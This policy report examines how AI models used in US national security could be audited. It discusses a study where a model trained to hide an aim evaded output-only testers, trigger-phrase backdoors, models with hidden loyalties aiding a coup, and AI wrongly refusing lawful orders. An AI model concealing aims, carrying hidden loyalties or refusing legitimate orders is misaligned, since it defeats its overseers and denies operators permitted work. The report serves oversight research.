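An auditor can learn different things from a model's outputs, its internals, the records of its training and the logs of its use. The supplier and the agency each hold only part of this evidence.

| Access | Usual holder | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Anyone who can run the model | Error rates, refusals, changes between versions | Behaviour that appears only with rare prompts |
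| Internals | The company, and sometimes the agency or its host | Signs of knowledge or aims that the answers conceal | Much of what the model computes, because current methods can interpret only part of it |
| Training records | The company | Where the data came from, what behaviour the company rewarded, who changed what | A few planted examples among billions, or steps that nobody recorded |
| Usage logs | The agency or its contractor | Who asked for what, and whether it broke the rules | Whether the answers were right, and any use outside the logged system |

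Output tests are the easiest to run, but they are poor at detecting deliberately concealed behavior. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million, testers who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of encountering the phrase (1 − 0.999999^10,000).

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested how much deeper access helps auditors. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it. The exercise was small and used only one planted aim, so it does not show how often auditors would succeed against a skilled saboteur.

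Logs are the best evidence of misuse by the agency itself. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but the safeguard cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector general could use the scores to choose which conversations to read. The scores may miss conduct that Anthropic did not think to look for, so the inspector general should also read a random sample of conversations.

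### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors examine the companies that build frontier models. Auditors would check each company's claims about safety and security and review its practices as a whole, including models it uses only internally. They would interview staff and have access to model internals, training processes and governance records. They would also see how the company allocates its computing power, which could expose an undisclosed training run.

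The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. No audit available today can therefore fully reassure the Pentagon if it fears that a supplier has deliberately hidden something in its model.

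Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would combine periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between. A finding about a model on a classified network might stay valid longer than one about a commercial service, because the deployed model stays fixed. The finding could still become misleading if the agency connected the model to new tools or gave it a new task.

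The proposal recommends particularly strong audit requirements for defence purchasing. An agency could ask for a satisfactory audit before it bought a model, without giving the auditors access to its network. The audit would help the agency judge the company, but someone with a security clearance would still have to examine how the agency used the model.

An October 2026 review by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, shows what outsiders can now conclude about a developer's risk claims (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It examined part of a report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

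METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Confidential access therefore changed METR's assessment, which supports the case for granting it. But a conclusion that depends on models' limited abilities will become less reassuring as models improve. The review is also not evidence about how any agency uses Claude.

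### Hidden loyalties and unlawful orders

Some researchers want auditors to look for a more specific danger, that AI could help a small group seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, points out that people who seize power have needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out decrees. If AI systems took over the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might need far fewer willing people.

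A model with a hidden loyalty could help the group. It would appear to serve the government while secretly advancing the interests of a company executive, an official or a foreign state. If engineers used that model to help build its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. The Forethought researchers recommend auditing models for such loyalties and training them to refuse to help with a coup. There is no known case of a hidden loyalty in a military model. But Anthropic's experiment with the four teams showed that developers can train a model to conceal an aim, and that testers with access only to outputs may not find it.

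In a related proposal, *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the person in charge tells them to, and that this matters especially for agents working for governments. American military law already expects something similar of soldiers, who may generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

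The main objection to letting a model refuse unlawful orders is that it puts a decision in the chain of command that no one can be held responsible for, whereas a commander can face trial for giving an unlawful order. The model may also lack the facts. It might refuse a strike on a hospital, which would normally be a crime, without knowing that the building has been empty for months and now holds a rocket launcher. An enemy who knew how the model assessed such cases could plant false signs to make it refuse. And if the company decides during training what counts as unlawful, it may regain the veto that Hegseth wanted to eliminate.

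Wrongful refusals could also be common. Suppose one order in 10,000 is clearly unlawful, and a model refuses 99% of those but also 0.5% of lawful orders. Out of a million orders, it would rightly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse about 5,000. Commanders would soon ignore or disable it. Developers could reduce wrongful refusals by having the model refuse only in flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest members of Congress to prevent a vote.

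A model could also send a doubtful order to a military lawyer, who could approve it on the record. This would preserve human command and leave evidence for an inspector general. It would be less useful in a coup because the lawyer might be part of the plot, so there would need to be a few refusals that no one in the chain of command could override.

Suppliers may be reluctant to build in such refusals on their own, because under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, good intentions do not protect a company that shapes its model in ways the secretary considers a risk. A government that wanted models that follow the law would have to ask for them in its contracts. The checks in NSPM-11 are aimed mainly at companies and foreign adversaries. They could help expose a model loyal to its maker, but they might not expose one loyal to the officials who appoint the testers.

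### Who tests the models now

According to Lin, the Pentagon's evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic answers the department's questions and requests but does not supervise the tests. Testing this way is more independent than relying on companies' benchmarks, the practice Kane and Chaudhry criticised. Both accounts may be accurate, because a department can test security and general behaviour carefully without measuring how well a model performs each military task.

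Besides helping to write the standard test methods due in October 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) was supposed to set up partnerships with willing companies through its AI Security Center by the same date. These could include joint red-team exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the NSA also began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk.

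Civilian testers have lost a formal role. Biden's 2024 memorandum made a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and gives the Commerce Department no task, although the centre can still test models by agreement with companies. None of these bodies is publicly known to check models on classified networks for hidden loyalties.

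## How the cases differ and who should do the reviewing

The table compares the nine cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What triggers scrutiny | When | Who reviews | What they may see | Does the finding bind? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential rules (NSPM-11) | Use of AI in a national security system | Tests required; other timing unknown | Agency officials | What the agency and its suppliers hold | An agency head can stop a system; no outsider can | The memorandum, but no governance policy |
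| US autonomous weapons | A weapon that selects its own targets, unless exempt | Before development, before fielding and after a substantial change | Three senior Pentagon officials at each stage | Plans, test results, legal reviews | Yes, unless waived | The rules, but no recent count of reviews |
| Pentagon testing | A place on the test office's list; for AI models, 500 users and other conditions | During development and before full production; one round of AI assessments by 2028 | Military testers, the test office and a planned AI team | The system and its test data | No | Little, since the test office took down its reports |
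| GAO's audit | A request from Congress or GAO's own choice | Usually once a programme is under way | GAO | Records and officials' answers, with limits on intelligence | No | A full report |
| US incident reporting (proposed) | A failure, near miss or security breach | After the event | Pentagon officials | Reports from troops or suppliers | Only for department-wide problems, in the House draft | Perhaps an unclassified yearly report |
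| US surveillance under section 702 | Yearly certification; each FBI search for an American | Yearly, and before and after each search | The surveillance court and Justice Department lawyers | Rules, compliance reports, search records | The court's does | Counts of targets and searches; redacted rulings |
| Dutch and Canadian supervisors | A request to use an intrusive power (Netherlands); the supervisor's own choice (both) | Before, during and after (Netherlands); mostly during or after (Canada) | TIB and CTIVD; NSIRA | Requests (TIB), the services' systems (CTIVD), almost any record (NSIRA) | TIB yes, CTIVD in part, NSIRA no | Dutch counts and inspection reports; no Canadian findings on AI yet |
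| Britain | An AI project's risk rating (defence); a warrant application (intelligence) | Before use, with yearly statements or warrant renewals | Ministry officials; judicial commissioners and inspectors | Risk assessments; applications and agency records | Approvals do, inspections mostly do not | A general summary (defence); a yearly report with errors (intelligence) |
| Commercial models on US classified networks | Delivery of a new model | Before operational use | Pentagon evaluators and cloud companies | The model's answers, but few training records | The Pentagon can reject a model | Mostly what emerged in a lawsuit |

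### Patterns across the cases

Reviewers inside an agency usually know its systems best but have the least freedom to object. The Pentagon's evaluators can query a new Claude model as often as they like, but they work for the department that wants to use it. Insiders can also overlook faults in software they use every day, as FBI staff did with the participants filter. GAO's auditors answer to Congress, but in 2026 they relied heavily on what officials told them about ten systems. The Dutch CTIVD is an exception, because its investigators are outsiders who can search the services' own systems. The trade-off between knowledge and independence therefore depends on how much access lawmakers give outsiders.

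Most outside reviewers see rules and records but not models. The surveillance court reads procedures and compliance reports, while the Dutch TIB and the British commissioners work mainly from written applications. A staff report listed on PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* page found that US intelligence agencies had updated their policies to comply with a presidential order on signals intelligence. Such checks are useful, but an agency with a faultless policy can still have an inaccurate model. The CTIVD and Canada's NSIRA have enough access to go further, but no outside reviewer in the table is publicly known to have run its own test cases through an agency's AI model.

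Review also tends to be heaviest before first use. American autonomous weapons and British defence projects go back to senior officials only if someone decides a change is large enough. The surveillance court and the TIB review programmes again every year or every few months, but they do so to renew permission to collect data, and an agency may adopt a new model in between. The Pentagon's handling of Claude is better in this respect, because evaluators test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. That is easier to arrange when a supplier delivers each version as a separate product.

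American AI rules require more reporting of exceptions than of ordinary use. The Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives the review of an autonomous weapon, but not when a programme decides that its weapon is exempt. Surveillance agencies, by contrast, publish totals for ordinary use, probably because warrants and searches are easy to count. Without such totals, the number of exceptions is hard to interpret. Twelve waivers would be much more alarming if officials had considered 15 weapons than if they had considered 300.

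### Six possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Access to secrets | Speed | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Low | Best on its own systems | Full | Same day | Yes |
| Inspector general | Moderate | Audits and investigations | Broad, but the secretary of defense can halt some audits | Months | No |
| Congress and GAO | High, apart from party loyalty | Thin in committees, better at GAO | Partial, especially on intelligence | Months or years | Only through laws and funding |
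| Court | High | Law | What the agency submits | Days for a warrant, months for a new programme | Yes |
| Expert board | High if its seats are filled and protected | Depends on its staff | Full if the law grants it | Days or months | If the law grants it |
| Technical institute | Depends on who funds and leads it | Best on models in general | Needs cleared staff and secure computers | Days or weeks | None at present |

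An agency has to review its own systems because nobody else could test every update. The weakness of self-review is divided loyalty. GAO notes that one Pentagon official has principal responsibility both for deploying AI across the department and for overseeing whether it is used responsibly. Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, suggests that Congress set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices and make them answerable directly to congressional committees. Managers would then find it harder to understaff or silence those offices, though the staff would still depend on the agency for promotion. Self-review is good enough for a tool that sorts travel claims, but the people who want a tool in service should not have the final say on it if it proposes targets.

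An inspector general is more independent and can trace a failure from the supplier's contract to the analyst's use of the system. Critics can question that independence because of the dismissals of January 2025 and the defence secretary's power to halt audits that require operational plans, though an audit of contracts or old test results may not need those plans. The larger limitation is that an inspector general works slowly and cannot stop a system, so the office is better suited to investigating failures than to deciding which systems may go ahead.

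### Legislatures and courts

Congress can change the law and withhold money, and voters can replace its members. Congress can also put personal pressure on officials who delay. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the Senate's defence bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Deeks's book, excerpted by the Miller Center, uses the Gulf of Tonkin incident to warn against withholding information from legislators. The White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. Deeks argues that members of Congress probably would not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam if more of them had known the truth.

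Legislators may not understand a secret model's test results. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force called for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policies while accepting that not all lawmakers are AI experts. In Just Security, Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on AI with permanent staff who would serve as an in-house think tank. Such a committee would build expertise, but it would have little leverage unless the existing defence and intelligence committees gave it some of theirs.

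GAO already provides some of that expertise. In a separate audit, GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and all four accepted its recommendations. A committee or an auditor can compare agencies in this way, but neither could approve each new version of a model quickly enough to be useful.

Courts are independent and have the power to stop an activity, which is why Britain and the United States both use judges to control surveillance. But judges depend mostly on the government for information. Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates when the government applies to monitor someone. Patel is not sure that it would, and proposes that Congress require the government to include this information in its applications. She also wants the court to examine AI in its periodic reviews of section 702. Given the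 error rates, judges could reasonably decide whether a model's intrusion on innocent people was proportionate. They would find it much harder to decide how often a drone may mistake a crane lorry for a missile launcher, because no statute sets a standard for that.

### Expert boards and technical institutes

A standing board can employ engineers as well as lawyers, and can follow a model from one agency to another. The Dutch supervisors show that a small board can also have binding power. The U.S. privacy board, however, has been largely idle since it lost its quorum. Even before that, only one member had served a full six-year term, and most had left after about three years. The 2024 proposal in Just Security attributes this partly to part-time membership, which Congress could change. Vacancies are harder to fix, and a board without members is less useful than a mediocre internal office.

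A technical institute would know the most about models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency built on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would normally spend 30 days reviewing the security of each frontier model before release. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before it could impose temporary limits, and 30 days to publish or file a written determination. Its remedies would range from a software patch to an emergency order, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines.

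Rasser expects critics to argue that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. He replies that the present system is worse, citing the events of June 2026. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. The Commerce Department then required a licence for any foreigner to use the models, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide for 18 days. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Rasser proposes protecting the new agency with staggered terms for its leaders, conflict-of-interest rules, public funding instead of industry fees, and reviews by GAO.

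These protections are sensible, but the centre would need to grow considerably. It has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter. The agency he proposes would also review models rather than their uses, so it could find that a model resists tampering without learning that an Army unit had begun using the model to choose targets.

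Federally funded research centres could examine particular uses more easily, because some already do classified work. A fellow's proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Pentagon designate such centres as outside assessors of the standards for evaluating frontier models. Centres that depend on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to give the Pentagon bad news. Brundage and colleagues suggest addressing a similar problem among private auditors with a body that audits them and can withdraw their accreditation. Congress could apply the same idea to these centres.

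### Dividing the work

None of the six reviewers is strong on every count, so it makes sense for different bodies to do the testing and make the decision. Congress could draw up a short list of dangerous uses. For those uses, engineers with security clearances at a technical institute or research centre could do the testing, and an outside board could decide whether the use may go ahead. Agencies would review everything else themselves, and inspectors general would investigate failures.

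The tool that proposes targets to 40 analysts might have too few users for the 2026 defence act to cover it. Engineers from outside the Army would measure how often the tool was wrong, in snow as well as in desert, and how many of its mistakes the analysts caught. The board would then decide where the Army could use it. Commanders would still decide on each strike. In an emergency, the Army could start using the tool at once and the board could rule within three working days, as British commissioners do with urgent warrants.

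The workload should be manageable if the list stays short. The small Dutch TIB rules on thousands of requests a year, although assessing a model takes far longer than reading a request to tap a phone.

A more serious objection is that an unelected board could deny soldiers a tool they need. Congress could address this by letting the defence secretary overrule the board in writing and requiring immediate notice to the defence committees. That would leave the final decision with someone who answers to an elected president. It would also give investigators a record of the board's warning if the tool later killed the wrong people.

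### Deeks's model from covert action

American law makes presidents take personal responsibility for some secret operations. Before a covert action, the president must find that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and, in most cases, must inform selected members of Congress. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes a similar statute for high-risk AI. It would apply to tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose exposure could foreseeably and seriously damage American diplomatic or military relations.

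The president would have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency could use such a tool. In it, the president would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that the tool was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The president would notify certain committees soon afterwards and keep telling them about significant failures and changes. Deeks also suggests banning high-risk AI that is likely to influence American politics or public opinion, which would limit the government's use of deepfakes.

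The targeting tool would probably need a determination, because its mistakes can kill people. The watchlist tool might not. Deeks lists tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, but a traveller on the watchlist might lose only a visa or a seat on a plane. Congress could widen the definition to cover such cases.

A signature also does little to ensure that a determination is accurate. Deeks's proposal would make the president weigh benefits against risks but does not call for an independent test, so the judgment could rest entirely on the agency's own figures. Senior officials are often poorly equipped to question those figures. In the passage excerpted by the Miller Center, Deeks quotes Richard Danzig's observation that they must make decisions about technologies "that did not exist at the time of their education". Requiring an outside test result with each determination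 would fix much of this problem.

Signing every determination might also take too much of a president's time, so Deeks suggests that cabinet-level officials could sign instead. If 5% of the Pentagon's 378 reported use cases were high-risk, the defence secretary would have about 19 to sign. Deeks expects the statute to prompt agencies' lawyers to review drafts together, as they have done for covert action, and this joint review may be the statute's greatest practical benefit.

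Patel supports reporting to Congress but doubts that Deeks's unofficial checks would add much. Deeks suggests that technology companies could restrain agencies that depend on them. Patel replies that companies may mislead the government about their products and are pressing it to adopt AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly supports both views, since the company refused two uses and then lost the department as a customer. Allies may have more leverage, because they often know which tools American forces use and those forces need their help.

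Others want limits in the annual defence act. Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026. An article in Just Security described these as among the first serious attempts by Congress to set safeguards in this area. In October, Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress, urged legislators to use the 2027 act to make the Pentagon protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations.

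### What became of the 2021 commission's proposals

Much of this debate repeats one from five years earlier. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) delivered its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* recommended a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every national security agency and military service. It also called for auditing and reporting requirements, a review mechanism for the riskiest systems, and a way for affected people to appeal.

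The commission had more detailed plans for AI that affects Americans' rights. According to Wiley Rein's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), it wanted risk and impact assessments for each new system and each significant update, and an office in each relevant agency to review systems before use. Including updates was wise, since NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* warned that a system that meets its requirements at one point may not continue to do so in operation.

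A January 2021 draft by NSCAI also proposed independent testing centres at national laboratories or research centres, with mandatory tests for high-stakes systems that could affect people in the United States or Americans abroad. It recommended using AI to help auditors, for example by spotting anomalies in records. AI could be useful here because no human team can read every answer a widely used model gives, but auditors would also have to check the AI they used.

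EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) welcomed the proposal for an independent auditor of AI systems but criticised the commission for not asking Congress to prohibit any uses. The criticism still holds in one respect, because procedures are easy to delay or drop.

Congress responded partly by asking for more information. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, the act required reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon, including what the department was doing about them and how much it was spending. Biden's 2024 framework included impact assessments and reviews before use, but Trump rescinded it. The Pentagon created a Responsible AI Division, then left most of its posts empty. The commission had also wanted a stronger privacy board, but the board now lacks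 a quorum. No independent auditor like the one the commission proposed is known to exist.

### Informing the public without disclosing secrets

A reviewer with a security clearance can learn a great deal about an agency's systems without the public learning anything. The simplest remedy is to publish counts. Suppose a board examines 12 of an agency's 30 high-risk systems, finds that three miss their accuracy standard, and stops one of them. It could publish all those figures without naming a system, describing a mission, or revealing a specific weakness to an enemy, such as a target recogniser that fails in snow. Citizens would still learn that a quarter of the sample had failed and that the board was willing to act.

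Counts can mislead readers or reveal sensitive information. If the board chose the 12 systems because they looked risky, the other 18 may be in better condition. A very small total can also reveal a new capability, for example if an agency's count of targeting tools rises from zero to one just after it buys a new drone. To reduce that risk, the board could combine several agencies' figures or publish them a year late. Counts can also be inaccurate if their definitions omit relevant cases, as when the FBI left out searches made with the participants filter.

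The public can learn more from a short description of a failure. The British commissioner, for example, explained in general terms why GCHQ had wrongly linked people to terrorism. American agencies could do something similar for their systems. Patel suggested that they publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI inventories, and pointed out that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already disclose some of their AI uses. Biden's rules had required these inventories, but Congress would now have to require them by law. She also wants important surveillance court opinions about AI to be reviewed for declassification.

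Reviewers can write two versions of the same report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies give full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. The Dutch CTIVD already publishes some of its findings and gives others to a parliamentary committee. Such a committee can at least check that the public version is not misleading, which the public cannot do.

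An agency that alone decides what is secret can remove embarrassing facts from reports along with dangerous ones. The 2024 proposal in Just Security would require an AI oversight body to seek declassification of its reports and to challenge agencies that classify too much. Rasser would require unclassified findings. Congress has been more tentative. EPIC's *Privacy, Surveillance, and AI in the FY’23 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA)* describes a provision that only told the director of national intelligence to study whether publishing more about intelligence activities was feasible and advisable.

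A duty to publish also needs a deadline that someone can enforce. The surveillance court's ruling on filtering tools is still secret, even though its release date has passed. Congress could give reviewers the right to issue their own unclassified summary whenever an agency misses a deadline.
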